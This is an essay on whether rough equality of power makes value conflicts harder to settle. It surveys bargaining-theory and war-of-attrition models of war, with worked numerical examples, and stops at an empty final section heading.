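# Does Rough Equality of Power Make Value Conflicts Harder to Settle?

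## Power, bargaining and what it means to settle a conflict

When two parties want different things and neither has the authority to overrule the other, each can bargain, fight, or wait for the other to give in. Their relative power affects which they choose and what each gets. Political scientists have studied this mostly between states, because no court or police force stands above states and a failed negotiation can end in war. The same reasoning applies to other pairs, such as litigants who could settle before trial, factions in a civil war, or people and AI systems with different aims. In each case, the question is whether a conflict is harder to settle when the two sides are about equally powerful than when one is clearly stronger.

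Scholars of international relations have disagreed about this question for decades. In *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, Powell (1996) describes two schools. Members of the preponderance-of-power school, such as A. F. K. Organski, argue that lopsided power keeps the peace, since the strong side gets what it wants without fighting and the weak side would be foolish to resist. Members of the balance-of-power school, such as Arnold Wolfers, argue that evenly matched power keeps the peace, because it limits what each side dares to demand.

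Both arguments identify a real effect. Suppose B grows weaker relative to A. B is then more willing to accept any given demand, which makes a fight less likely. But A knows this and demands more, which makes a fight more likely. Organski's school stresses the first effect and Wolfers's school the second, and the net result is unclear without knowing which is larger. In *Peace, War, and the Balance of Power*, Wagner (1994) observed that scholars had by then defended every possible relation between power and war, including no relation. He argued that each one follows from some plausible set of premises.

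Two sides are at parity if each would have a roughly even chance of winning a fight between them. Under preponderance, or dominance, one side would very probably win. Both terms describe the likely result of a fight, whereas capability is what a side can do with its arms, skill and computing power. Capability affects the chance of winning, but so do terrain, surprise and the quality of the plan, so a side with the larger army can still face even odds. A value conflict is a dispute in which the sides rank outcomes differently. Two states that want the same province have a value conflict, and so do two factions that want opposite laws on abortion. The dispute over the province is about how to divide something both sides want, but the dispute over abortion may not reduce to that.

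### The bargaining range

Most current work starts from a simple model that Fearon (1995) used in *Rationalist Explanations for War* to pose a puzzle. Both sides lose something by fighting, so whatever the outcome, they could have agreed on it beforehand and kept what the fighting destroyed. A state's expectation of gain therefore does not fully explain why it went to war. One also has to explain why the two sides did not find the deal that would have left both better off.

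Let the thing in dispute be worth 1 to a side that gets all of it. A deal gives A a share x and B the remaining 1 − x. If the two fight, A wins everything with probability p and B wins everything with probability 1 − p. Whoever wins, A loses an amount a and B loses an amount b by fighting. A's fighting payoff, which is what it can expect from open conflict after these losses, is therefore p − a, and B's is 1 − p − b. Neither side will accept a deal worth less than its fighting payoff. A therefore needs x to be at least p − a, and B needs 1 − x to be at least 1 − p − b, which means x can be at most p + b. Any share for A between p − a and p + b is better than fighting for both sides. This bargaining range has width a + b, the total that the two sides save by not fighting.

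Suppose fighting would cost each side 0.1. At parity, with p = 0.5, each side has a fighting payoff of 0.4, and any share for A between 0.4 and 0.6 will do. Now make A much stronger, with p = 0.8. A's fighting payoff rises to 0.7 and B's falls to 0.1, so the range runs from 0.7 to 0.9. The whole range has moved in A's favor, but it is exactly as wide as before. (At the extreme it runs into the edge of the prize. With p = 0.95 the formula gives 0.85 to 1.05, and since A cannot get more than everything, the range stops at 1.)

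Fearon measures the costs a and b relative to what each side stands to gain, so a side that cares little about the prize has a high cost of fighting even if it would suffer little damage. Bargaining strength therefore depends on more than the odds of victory. If A would win with probability 0.8 but cares so little that a = 0.5, A would settle for anything above 0.3 of the prize.

Fearon needs three assumptions for the range to exist:

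- There is some true probability that A would win, and the sides know this even if they disagree about what it is.
- Neither side likes gambling for its own sake. A side that prefers a sure half to an even chance of all or nothing will accept more deals, and if both sides feel this way, a range exists even when fighting costs nothing.
- The prize can be divided finely enough for some division to fall inside the range.

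Fearon treats x as any position on a line between A's favorite outcome and B's, not only a division of territory or money. The model therefore also covers a value conflict if there are intermediate outcomes that both sides would rank between the extremes.

### A baseline in which power makes no difference

The range alone does not determine which deal the sides will reach. If A can make one final demand and knows B's costs, A will ask for p + b, the most that B would concede. That is 0.6 at parity and 0.9 when A is dominant, and B accepts in both cases. Powell similarly finds that sides who can trade offers and counteroffers indefinitely never fight, however power is distributed, as long as each knows the other's payoffs. In the simplest model, then, the distribution of power affects how much each side gets but not whether they agree.

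The idea goes back at least to *How a War Ends* (Wittman, 1979), an article about countries already at war. Wittman argues that a war continues unless both sides believe a settlement would leave them better off. He showed that raising one side's probability of winning may not make a settlement more likely, because that side then wants better terms and its opponent is more willing to grant them. This view is now close to orthodox. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025), a short survey of the field, holds that the stronger side can expect the better deal, but that its strength makes war neither more nor less likely.

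One might suspect that this result is trivial, since a model in which nobody ever fights can hardly show that power affects fighting. But it also holds in a version where war really can happen. Suppose A does not know B's cost of fighting and thinks that it could equally well be anything from 0 to 0.2. A's own cost is still 0.1, and both sides agree on p. A has to choose how far above p to pitch its demand. Call this extra amount m. B will fight if its cost turns out to be less than m, which happens with probability m/0.2. A therefore expects

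p + m(1 − m/0.2) − 0.1(m/0.2) = p + 0.5m − 5m²

and does best by setting m = 0.05. At parity A demands 0.55. With p = 0.8 A demands 0.85. The chance that B refuses and fights is 0.05/0.2, or one in four, in both cases. A runs this risk for an expected gain of only 0.0125 over the safe demand of p. According to Powell, Fearon had found in an earlier paper that the probability of war in a game of this kind is "completely insensitive" to the distribution of power.

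The two effects cancel exactly here because a rise in p adds as much to A's payoff from fighting as it takes from B's, and because each side values an extra slice of the prize the same however large its share. If the sides dislike risk, the effects need not cancel, and strengthening a disadvantaged side can even make war less likely, although that side then asks for more. The example also assumes that A is as unsure about B at parity as under preponderance, that the losses from fighting are the same in both cases, and that p does not change after the deal. Anyone who thinks that parity makes conflicts harder or easier to settle has to say which of these assumptions is wrong. Powell's own model also differs from the baseline by including what each side already holds.

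### Why deals fail

Fearon gives three reasons why the sides might fail to reach a deal even if there is always one that is better than fighting. Most later work builds on the first two.

**Private information.** One side may know something about its own strength, costs or resolve that the other does not. In the worked example, A's ignorance of B's costs alone produced a one-in-four chance of war, even though the two agreed about who would probably win. Disagreement about the odds can do more damage, because it can make every deal in the bargaining range look worse than war to at least one side. If A and B each feel certain of victory, and fighting costs each 0.1, each will insist on at least 0.9 of a prize worth 1. More generally, no deal looks acceptable to both if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1 + a + b.

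Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders and most European observers thought Russia would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. If we read "almost certainly" as 0.9, the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to 1.4, and the total costs of fighting would have had to exceed 0.4 of the stakes for any compromise to look better than war to both governments. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region than Russia had about Japan's, and knew more about the quality of its own largely untested army.

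Fearon argues that both sides in a negotiation have reasons to misrepresent facts such as their military strength. Russia had no reason to believe a Japanese boast about its army, since a weak Japan would have made the same boast. Explaining the war plan might have been more convincing, but it would also have given Russia the chance to prepare for it. Resolve was similarly hard to communicate in July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the German foreign secretary had already written that some "blustering" from St. Petersburg was certain. It carried little information because Russia could easily have given the same warning without intending to fight. Mobilizing troops is more convincing because a less resolute state would hesitate to do it, but it also brings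 war closer.

Private information makes war possible but not inevitable. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. In the worked example, the same uncertainty and the same demand lead to peace three times out of four.

A **commitment problem** arises when both sides can see a deal that beats fighting, but at least one of them could not be trusted to keep it. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. With no sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can rely on the other's promise.

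A large enough advantage from striking first creates the same problem between states. Suppose two equal sides would each bear war costs of 0.1, and A would win with probability 0.65 if it attacked first but only 0.35 if B did. A deal must give A at least 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 to keep A from attacking, but no more than 0.35 + 0.1 = 0.45 to keep B from attacking, so no division works. Yet if the two could bind themselves not to attack, an even split would leave both better off than war. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been this large in practice, and thinks it more plausible that they narrow the range of acceptable deals and so make other problems worse. Fearon gives more weight to the case in which one side expects to grow stronger and cannot promise not to use its new strength to reopen the deal.

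**Indivisible prizes.** Some prizes seem to allow only all-or-nothing outcomes. Fearon's examples are which prince should sit on the Spanish throne and, in domestic politics, abortion. With p = 0.5 and costs of 0.1, giving everything to A or everything to B falls well outside the range of 0.4 to 0.6. Still, Fearon finds this explanation less compelling than the other two. States can often add money or concessions on other issues, and they could in principle take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to allocate construction contracts. A reign could be divided too, but no one suggested that rival claimants to the Spanish throne alternate, because that would have been politically unworkable at home.

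Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that indivisibility is not a separate cause of war. Even when the prize can't be divided, there are agreements that both sides prefer to fighting. For example, two rivals for a throne could hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning as a war would, and both would avoid the losses from fighting. But the loser of the lottery may decide to fight anyway, so on this view the obstacle is that the sides can't bind themselves to accept the result. This seems right for thrones, but whether it is right for moral convictions depends on whether the people who hold them would agree to a lottery in the first place.

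### Four meanings of "harder to settle"

The claim that parity makes conflicts harder to settle could mean at least four things: that open conflict is more likely to break out, that it lasts longer, that it does more damage, or that the eventual settlement is less likely to last. One of these can be true without the others, and rival views often address different ones. Organski's claim that a much stronger side need not fight to get its way is about whether fighting starts. It does not imply that the weaker side will still keep to the terms ten years later. Likewise, evidence that fights between equals last longer would not show that equals fight more often.

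Even violent conflicts vary widely in length. Powell's 2006 article cites a count of seventy-eight interstate wars between 1816 and 1985, which lasted about fifteen months on average, with only thirteen lasting three years or more. Civil wars last much longer. Of 123 that began between 1945 and 1999, seventy lasted at least five years. Powell uses such cases to argue that what starts a war may not be what keeps it going. Private information is a good explanation for the early phase of a conflict but a poor one for the eighth year of an insurgency, because by then each side has had ample opportunity to learn what the other can do.

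Wittman found that a reduction in hostilities may make a settlement less likely and so prolong a war. In the model, less destructive fighting raises the value of fighting for both sides, which narrows the bargaining range. A low-level conflict that neither side finds very painful may therefore outlast a savage one. Which of the two is harder to settle depends on whether difficulty is measured by duration or losses.

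Doubt about whether a settlement would last can prolong a war. Reiter (2010) points out that mounting losses and fading hopes of victory should push a state toward peace, but only if it believes that the other side will keep the peace. A state that expects its opponent to break the terms may fight on for a victory that would make the opponent's promises unnecessary.

None of the four meanings is about fairness. With p = 0.95 and costs of 0.1, B's payoff from fighting is −0.05, so B would rather give up the entire prize than fight. Such a conflict can end quickly and without fighting, which makes it very easy to settle under the first three meanings. B may still have had the better claim, since the merit of a claim affects the calculation only if it changes the odds of winning or how much a side is willing to sacrifice.

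## The view that near-equals settle less easily

In the baseline model, A demands more when it is stronger, which cancels out B's greater willingness to concede. Organski's case for preponderance is most convincing where demands do not grow with power. In a passage from *World Politics* (1968) that Powell quotes, Organski writes that the much stronger side "need not fight at all to get what it wants." Suppose A wants 0.7 of the prize and has no use for more, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. At parity, B's expected payoff from fighting is 0.4, so B will not settle for the remaining 0.3. If A would win with probability 0.8, B's expected payoff from fighting falls to 0.1, and B accepts the 0.3.

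Some demands are limited in this way. A government that wants its neighbor to expel a rebel group may have nothing else to ask for, however strong it becomes. But a government that wants land or money can usually ask for more. If A responds to its new strength by demanding 0.95, B would keep only 0.05 and would rather fight. So Organski's argument needs a reason why the strong side's demands stop growing before they offset its advantage.

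### Disagreement about who would win

The historian Geoffrey Blainey's argument in *The Causes of War* (1973) does not depend on limited demands. Blainey looked at how wars end, because that is when both sides can see who was stronger. Blainey found that peace was most secure just after a crushing victory, the opposite of what we would expect if an even balance kept the peace. Many eighteenth-century wars ended in near deadlock, and new ones soon followed. The War of the Austrian Succession ended in 1748, after eight years, with a treaty that mostly affirmed the status quo, and the Seven Years' War began in 1756. The Napoleonic Wars, the Franco-Prussian War and the two world wars ended decisively, and in Blainey's view they were followed by perhaps Europe's most pronounced periods of peace in three centuries.

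Blainey's explanation is that "war is a dispute about the measurement of power." He compares diplomats to merchants who trade without an agreed currency. When each side overvalues its own bargaining power, they cannot agree on terms. France and Prussia each went to war in 1870 fairly confident of winning. Blainey also cites the sociologist Georg Simmel, who observed in 1904 that the best way to prevent a war would be to know exactly how strong the rivals are relative to each other, but that often only fighting the war reveals this.

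The historical evidence is suggestive at best. The peace after 1918 lasted twenty-one years, not much longer than the fifteen Blainey gives for the Anglo-French peace of 1763. A crushing defeat also removes leaders and armies, and this may have kept the peace afterwards, rather than agreement about relative strength. Blainey denies that decisive victory was the only cause.

Formally, this is the earlier condition that no deal looks acceptable to both sides if their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1 + a + b. If A puts its own chance of winning at pA and B puts A's chance at pB, the condition becomes

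pA − pB > a + b.

Suppose fighting would cost each side 0.1 of the prize's value. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.65 and B puts A's chance at 0.35, A insists on at least 0.55 of the prize and B will concede at most 0.45, so they cannot settle. If the estimates are 0.95 and 0.85, A insists on at least 0.85 and B will concede up to 0.95, so they can settle.

Only the gap between the estimates matters here, not how close they are to one half. Estimates of 0.95 and 0.65 would also block a deal, even though both sides expect A to win. Two sides that agree they are equal have the same bargaining range as two sides that agree on any other odds. Blainey wrote of an "agreed preponderance," and on this account the agreement, not the preponderance, makes a deal possible. Preponderance does limit how far the sides can disagree. If both put A's chance above 0.8, their estimates cannot differ by more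 than 0.2. But Blainey's argument supports the preponderance school only if near-equals are more likely to disagree.

### Why errors matter more between near-equals

One reason to expect this is that a small error about strength has a larger effect on the odds when the sides are close. Suppose A has strength x, B has strength y, and A wins with probability

p = x^m/(x^m + y^m).

The exponent m measures how reliably the stronger side wins. If m = 4 and the sides are equal, p is 0.5, and someone who overrates A's strength by 10 percent will estimate p at 0.59. When A is twice as strong as B, p is 0.94, and the same mistake raises the estimate only to 0.96. In general, a small percentage error about strength shifts the estimate of p by about m·p(1 − p) times the error, and p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half.

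Suppose both sides overrate their own relative strength by the same percentage, and total fighting costs are still 0.2. Between equals, an error of about 11 percent on each side is enough to rule out every deal. When A is twice as strong, the error would have to be about 45 percent on each side.

This may also explain something puzzling in Blainey's history. Eight years of deadlock ought to have convinced both sides that they were about equal, and that agreement should have kept the peace. But an agreement that two sides are equal is fragile, because a minor army reform or a slightly more confident new leader can move the estimates apart again. After a decisive war, changes of that size make little difference. Even then, Blainey notes, the agreement rarely lasted a generation, as memories faded and legends glossed over the defeat. (If one side really is overtaking the other, there is also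 the problem of whether it can promise not to reopen the deal later.)

The result depends heavily on m. With m = 1, a 10 percent error moves p by about 0.02 both at equality and at two to one, so equality makes little difference. The argument therefore applies to contests in which a modest advantage usually brings victory, and much less to those decided largely by luck. It also assumes that people misjudge strength by similar percentages whether or not the sides are evenly matched.

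### An uncertain outcome is not a disagreement

If both sides think the odds are even, they can settle because they agree about the odds, even though the outcome is as uncertain as it can be. Two sides that know nothing about their relative strength, and admit it, should both put their chances at about one half. A simpler argument, that parity leads to war because nobody can tell who would win, confuses uncertainty about the outcome with disagreement about the odds. The danger comes from confidence that the evidence does not support. Schub argues in *Are You Certain?* that leaders and advisers often overstate how precisely they know an opponent, especially when they leave senior diplomats out of the assessment or when the leader has no combat experience. In those cases, greater certainty can make war more likely.

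If the sides dislike risk, an uncertain outcome makes settlement easier. In a simple example that ignores the costs of fighting, each side values a share of the prize at its square root, so a sure quarter is worth as much as an even chance of everything or nothing. At parity, each side would accept any share above 0.25, which leaves a bargaining range of width 0.5. With p = 0.8, A needs 0.64 and B needs 0.04, so the width falls to 0.32. The range is widest at parity because the outcome of war is most uncertain there. The sides could settle even with the estimates of 0.65 and 0.35 that prevented a deal in the earlier example, since each would accept 0.42 of the prize.

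Dislike of risk could also explain why wars became rarer over Blainey's two centuries. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013), Fearon notes that the frequent wars of 1648 to 1789 were mostly long contests of attrition, while the rarer wars of 1815 to 1914 tended to be short and turn on decisive battles. Blainey thinks decisive wars brought peace by showing who was stronger. Fearon points out that military outcomes vary more when attackers have the advantage, which can favor peace if states dislike risk. The pattern fits both explanations, so it isn't evidence for Blainey's over the other.

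Bas and Schub (2016), in *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, argue that states are on average more cautious when the outcome of a war is harder to predict. Chicago Policy Review's summary of their work, *When Does War Transpire?* (2017), reports that they account for third parties as well as the two opponents and find that states avoid wars with uncertain outcomes. However, Bas and Schub consider the balance of power an imprecise measure of uncertainty, so their finding does not show that parity itself makes states cautious.

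### Should two optimists think again?

Fey and Ramsay (2007) raise a deeper objection to Blainey in *Mutual Optimism and War*. They ask why two rational sides wouldn't each become less confident on seeing that the other is willing to fight.

They illustrate the point with a dice game that neither player should ever agree to play. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, each pays a small fee and the higher number wins. If either declines, nothing happens. If Alice rolls a 4, Bob's number is more likely to be lower than higher, but he would not agree to play with a 3 or less. If he agrees, her 4 can at best tie, so she should decline. Bob can reason in the same way, so neither will play with a 4. That makes a 5 a bad bet too, because it can then at best tie. If both play only with a 6, they are sure to tie and lose the fee, so they should decline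 with a 6 as well.

When one side has had good news about its own army, its opponent's readiness to fight suggests that the opponent has had good news too. Fey and Ramsay prove a general version of this argument. Across all the situations in which both sides would choose war, their average chances of winning must add up to 1, and so must their average shares in a settlement. Since fighting also does damage, they cannot both be right to expect more from war than from settling.

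The proof assumes that the sides start with the same beliefs and differ only because they have since learned different things. It holds even if leaders ignore some bad news, but it can fail if the sides start with different beliefs. National legends about past victories might produce such differences, so Blainey's argument may apply better to real governments than to ideally rational ones.

The proof also assumes that either side can obtain a settlement by choosing to negotiate, even if the other stands firm. In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar (2011) think this assumption produces the result. In one of their examples, war is worth 0.25 to each side, and the available settlement gives one side 0.8 and the other 0.2. The second side would rather fight, but under Fey and Ramsay's rules the first can impose the settlement anyway. In a real crisis, a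 side that wants peace has to offer terms its opponent likes at least as well as war.

Slantchev and Tarar add that a crisis differs from a bet on dice because a weak state has reason to bluff, while a player with a low roll gains nothing by pretending to want to play. An opponent therefore learns much less from a show of willingness to fight. This seems a good reply to the claim that states must correct their optimism before war breaks out.

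It does not support Blainey's claim in its original form, though. In Slantchev and Tarar's main model, war occurs exactly when both sides are optimistic, but only one side has private information. Fey and Ramsay (2011) reply in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* that mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war when either side can start one.

Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, even describe a war between two pessimists. Each side can keep half the prize in peace, and each has a one-in-three chance of having a hidden weakness. Two sound sides have even odds against each other, and a sound side beats a weak one 65 percent of the time. A sound side therefore rates its chance at 0.55, and if fighting costs it 0.1, war looks worse than peace. But suppose it expects any sound opponent to attack. Its own choice then matters only if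 the opponent holds back, which would mean that the opponent is weak. Attacking a weak opponent is worth 0.55, more than the half it has, so it attacks. Two equals can thus end up at war although neither expected to profit from it. (If neither expects the other to attack, they can also remain at peace.)

### Uncertainty about strength

Mutual optimism is therefore not the general cause of war that Blainey took it to be. But parity can still make war more likely between rational sides if one of them is unsure how strong the other is, as Slantchev and Tarar's model shows. Suppose B knows its own strength, but A knows only that one of the two is 1.1 times as strong as the other and thinks there is a 40 percent chance that B is the stronger. Using the earlier formula with m = 4, A would win with probability 0.41 against a strong B and 0.59 against a weak one. If war costs each side 0.1, A can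 demand 0.51, which B will accept either way, or 0.69, which only a weak B will accept. Counting the risk of war, the larger demand is worth about 0.54 to A on average, so A makes it, and war follows if B is strong, which has a 40 percent chance.

If A is about one and a half times as strong as B, with the same 10 percent uncertainty in either direction, A would win with probability 0.78 or 0.88. A can safely demand a share of 0.88. A riskier demand of 0.98 is worth only 0.86 on average, so A makes the safe demand and there is no war. At about two to one, A can demand everything, and even a strong B would give in rather than fight.

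In general, A takes the risk if it puts the probability that B is strong below s/(s + a + b), where s is the difference between A's chances against a weak B and a strong one. The same doubt about B's strength produces a larger s near parity, which makes A more willing to take the risk. The baseline example gave a different answer because A was unsure about B's costs, and that doubt has the same effect at any p. Taylor (2024), in *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty*, finds a similar threshold in a model of a government that faces an armed group of uncertain power. The government chooses a division that guarantees peace when the uncertainty is low and accepts some risk of war when it is high.

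Parity does not always matter even here. If A thought there was only a 20 percent chance that B was strong, it would gamble both at parity and at three to two, and war would be equally likely in both cases.

The effect would also be hard to see from outside. Counting soldiers and factories can show that two states are close in capability, but not how unsure each is about the other. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke argues that war usually results from things that neither researchers nor the participants can observe beforehand. If so, visible parity should predict war only weakly. *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter in an online text on conflict research, finds that unequal pairs of states fight less often in data for 1816 to 2014, but by a negligible margin.

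## Wars of attrition between equals and unequals

Many conflicts have no decisive battle. During a strike, a company and its workers both lose money every day, and each side waits for the other to give in. Two political parties can do the same over a budget, as can two firms in a market too small for both. In such a war of attrition, both sides suffer losses for as long as it lasts, and the first to quit loses the prize. Misjudging who would win a battle matters less here because the outcome depends on who quits first. Whether equals hold out longer than unequals is therefore a separate question.

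### Two equal sides

Maynard Smith (1974) developed the war of attrition model in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* to explain contests in which two animals display at each other without touching until one leaves. Suppose the prize is worth 10 to each side, and each loses 1 per unit of time until one quits.

Each side can choose only how long to hold out, and no single time works if everyone chooses it. If all contestants held out for 3 units, one that held out slightly longer would always win. If all held out for 8 units, each would give up 8 for an even chance of gaining 10, and one that quit immediately would do better. So Maynard Smith looked for a pattern of random quitting times that would be stable once everyone followed it.

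To find it, consider a side that is still in the contest. Waiting for another short time dt costs it c·dt. If its rival quits at a rate λ, waiting also brings a chance λ·dt of winning a prize worth v. The side will quit at unpredictable times only if it is indifferent between quitting and waiting, which requires

c = λv, or λ = c/v.

Here v is the prize's value to the side that is waiting, and λ is the rate at which its rival quits. Each side therefore quits at a rate equal to the cost per unit of time divided by the prize's value to its rival.

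In the example, each side quits at a rate of 0.1, so the fight ends at a rate of 0.2 and lasts 5 units of time on average. Fighting takes an average of 5 from each side, and the total of 10 equals the full value of the prize. Each side has an even chance of winning the prize, so its expected gain is 5 minus 5, or zero, the same as if it had given up at the start.

If the cost of fighting fell to 0.5 per unit of time, the average fight would last 10 units, and the two sides together would still spend as much as the prize is worth. At the original cost, about one fight in seven lasts more than 10 units, by which time each side has spent the full value of the prize. Even then, the fight will last another 5 units on average, because neither side can recover its money by quitting.

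A side's strength in this game is the value it places on the prize relative to its cost of holding out. Levin (2004) points out in *Wars of Attrition* that a side whose value and cost both double is no stronger or weaker. Capability matters only if it lowers one side's cost of holding out or raises the other's. A great power with even odds in every battle can still be the weaker side if it cares much less about the result. Maynard Smith set aside contests such as the pushing matches of male deer, which the larger, stronger animal wins because of its size.

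### An odd result for unequal sides

If the prize is worth 5 to A and 10 to B, and the cost is 1 for each, the same formula gives a quitting rate of 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B. A therefore wins two times in three, although A values the prize half as much as B does. If the prize were worth 20 to B, B would win only one time in five.

This happens because each side's rate of quitting has to keep the other side indifferent between quitting and staying in. B values the prize highly, so B would consider quitting only if A were very unlikely to quit soon. A values it less, so A needs a better chance of an early victory to stay in.

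Even in this strange equilibrium, equality has some effect on how long fights last. If each side loses 1 unit of value per unit of time, the average length is v₁v₂/(v₁ + v₂). When the two values add up to 20, fights last an average of 5 units of time at 10 and 10, 3.75 at 5 and 15, and 1.8 at 2 and 18. The effect is gradual, though, and the equilibrium also implies, implausibly, that the less interested side usually wins.

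Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson (1986), in *Reputation and Patience in the "War of Attrition"*, rejected that prediction and argued that the weaker side should concede immediately. This is an equilibrium too. If A expects B to hold out forever, A does best to quit at once, and B wins without having to fight. But the reverse is also an equilibrium, with B quitting because it expects A to hold out forever. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, proved that one-sided outcomes of this kind always exist, sometimes alongside a continuum of outcomes with random quitting. The basic game therefore doesn't determine who will yield or whether there will be a fight.

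Kornhauser and colleagues chose between these outcomes by allowing for the possibility that a side follows a fixed, irrational strategy. They showed that this can leave a single equilibrium, in which the weaker side (for example, the more impatient one) concedes immediately. If that is right, clearly unequal sides don't fight at all, and long wars of attrition occur only between roughly equal sides.

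Equality does not make a fight inevitable, however. Maynard Smith pointed out that two rational contestants would rather toss a coin than fight, and that any visible difference between them can settle the contest instead. Suppose everyone follows the rule that whoever arrived first is prepared to hold out for longer than the prize is worth, and whoever arrived later leaves at once. Nobody gains by breaking this rule, and in the example each side's expected payoff is 5 instead of zero. The opposite rule, under which the first to arrive leaves, would work equally well.

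Maynard Smith cites an experiment by Hans Kummer with hamadryas baboons. Kummer left a male alone with an unfamiliar female for fifteen minutes while a second male watched, then let in the second male, who avoided a conflict. When Kummer repeated the experiment with another female and reversed the males' roles, the first to arrive again kept the female, so fighting ability cannot explain who gave way. Nalebuff and Riley (1985), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, found that there is generally a continuum of such lopsided equilibria even when each side knows only its own value for the prize.

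Two equals can settle immediately if they agree on who should yield, much as Blainey thought that agreement about relative strength kept the peace. A clear difference in strength is an obvious basis for agreeing on who should yield, but equals need another basis and may disagree about which one applies. In a territorial dispute, for example, each government may claim to have been there first.

### Reputations for stubbornness

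Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, show how a war of attrition can grow out of ordinary bargaining. Two sides must divide a prize worth 1. Each has a small chance of being stubborn, meaning that it always demands the same share and never accepts less. An ordinary side can imitate a stubborn one. If it makes a softer offer, it reveals that it is not stubborn, which gives its opponent a strong reason to hold out. When the sides can make offers frequently, each side's only real choices at any moment are therefore to keep holding out or to accept the other's demand.

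Suppose two equally patient sides each demand 0.6 of a prize worth 1. A side that concedes gets 0.4 immediately. By waiting, it loses interest on that 0.4 at a discount rate r, but gains an extra 0.2 if the other side concedes. For the loss and the expected gain to balance, each side must concede at a rate of 0.4r/0.2, or 2r. If the discount rate is 10 percent a year, the concession rate is 0.2 a year.

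The longer a side holds out, the more likely it is to be stubborn. Suppose each side initially thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the other is stubborn. If neither has conceded after about fifteen years, each becomes certain that the other is stubborn, because an ordinary side would have conceded by then. Neither concedes at the start. Unless both are stubborn, which happens in one case in 400, they reach a deal after about two and a half years on average. The delay destroys more than a fifth of the value of the prize.

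Suppose instead that A has a 5 percent chance of being stubborn and B only a 1 percent chance. If both conceded at the usual rate from the start, B would be certain that A was stubborn after fifteen years, but A would need twenty-three years to be certain about B. An ordinary B would have no reason to continue once it was sure that A would never yield. In the only equilibrium, B concedes immediately with 80 percent probability. If B doesn't concede then, the chance that it is stubborn rises from 1 percent to 0.01/0.2, or 5 percent, and the two continue as equals.

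In this case an ordinary A can expect 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56 and an ordinary B can expect 0.4. Together they lose about 4 percent of the prize to delay, compared with 20 percent when their reputations are equal. Parity clearly makes this conflict harder to settle, although it is parity in reputation, which is unrelated to who would win a battle.

How nearly equal the sides must be for a fight to be likely depends on what differs between them. If A has a 5 percent chance of being stubborn and B has a 4 percent chance, B concedes at once only 20 percent of the time, so near-equals still usually fight. A small difference in patience matters more when stubbornness is rarer. When both sides are equally likely to be stubborn but A's discount rate is 10 percent lower than B's, B concedes at once 26 percent of the time if the chance of stubbornness is 5 percent, and 75 percent of the time if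 it is one in a million.

The waste between equals also depends on both sides demanding more than half. Abreu and Gul find that when each side can choose among many possible demands and stubbornness is very rare, there is almost no delay, and two equally patient sides each get about half.

### When neither side knows how much the other cares

In these examples, each side knows what the prize is worth to the other. Levin also works through the case in which each side knows only its own value. If each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20, so that the average is still 10, and holding out costs 1 per unit of time, a side with a low value quits early and the side that values the prize more always wins. The fight lasts about 3.3 units on average instead of 5, so private information shortens the contest here, although it can start a war between bargainers.

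*Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) reports a similar result for contests in which holding out carries a growing risk of disaster. In the model, conceding is worth 1, prevailing is worth 1 plus some benefit, and a disaster leaves both sides with nothing. If each side knows only that its benefit averages 0.5, someone concedes before disaster 80 percent of the time. If each learns its own benefit, which could be anything from 0 to 1, that rises to 87 percent. The figure rises because one concession ends the contest, so sides with little to gain prevent more disasters by quitting early than sides with a lot to gain cause by holding out. Doubling every benefit lowers the figure from 87 to 79 percent, so two equals are in more danger when both have more to gain.

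These results apply to sides that look alike beforehand. In *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, Myatt (2005) studies what happens when one side seems more likely to value the prize highly. To get a single answer, Myatt adds a small complication, such as a distant deadline or a slight chance that a side is unable to quit. As the complication becomes negligible, the side that seems less likely to value the prize highly almost always gives up immediately, even if it actually values the prize more.

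The reason is that only a side with an extremely high value would carry out a threat to fight for a very long time. In one of Myatt's examples, the prize is worth 1 to A on average and two thirds to B, and each value follows an exponential distribution. A is only 1.6 times as likely as B to value the prize above 1, but 12 times as likely to value it above 5 and 148 times as likely to value it above 10. A's threat to hold out therefore becomes more believable relative to B's as the threatened fight gets longer. In the limit, B concedes even in the 40 percent of cases where B values the prize more.

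Extreme valuations of the prize matter so much that a side whose valuation is harder to predict can have the advantage even if its average valuation is lower. *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition* (Myatt, 2025) confirms that greater uncertainty about a side's valuation tends to make that side stronger.

The weaker side quits at once only if the complication is tiny, so wars of attrition can also occur between sides that don't look almost exactly alike. With a deadline of 10 in the same example, a B with a typical value still wins 15 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent if the prize always went to the side that valued it more. For any fixed deadline, fighting returns as the sides become more alike. Myatt acknowledges that real contests often drag on, and suggests that a side that looks weaker may stay in because early fighting could change how strong each side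 appears.

After the First World War, several European countries struggled to decide who would pay for closing their budget deficits. Britain settled the question quickly, which the economists Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen attributed to the Conservatives' dominance. Myatt interprets that dominance as perceived strength in a war of attrition, and this reading fits the theory. However, it is only one case, and Britain differed from its neighbors in other ways.

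### When fortunes change during the fight

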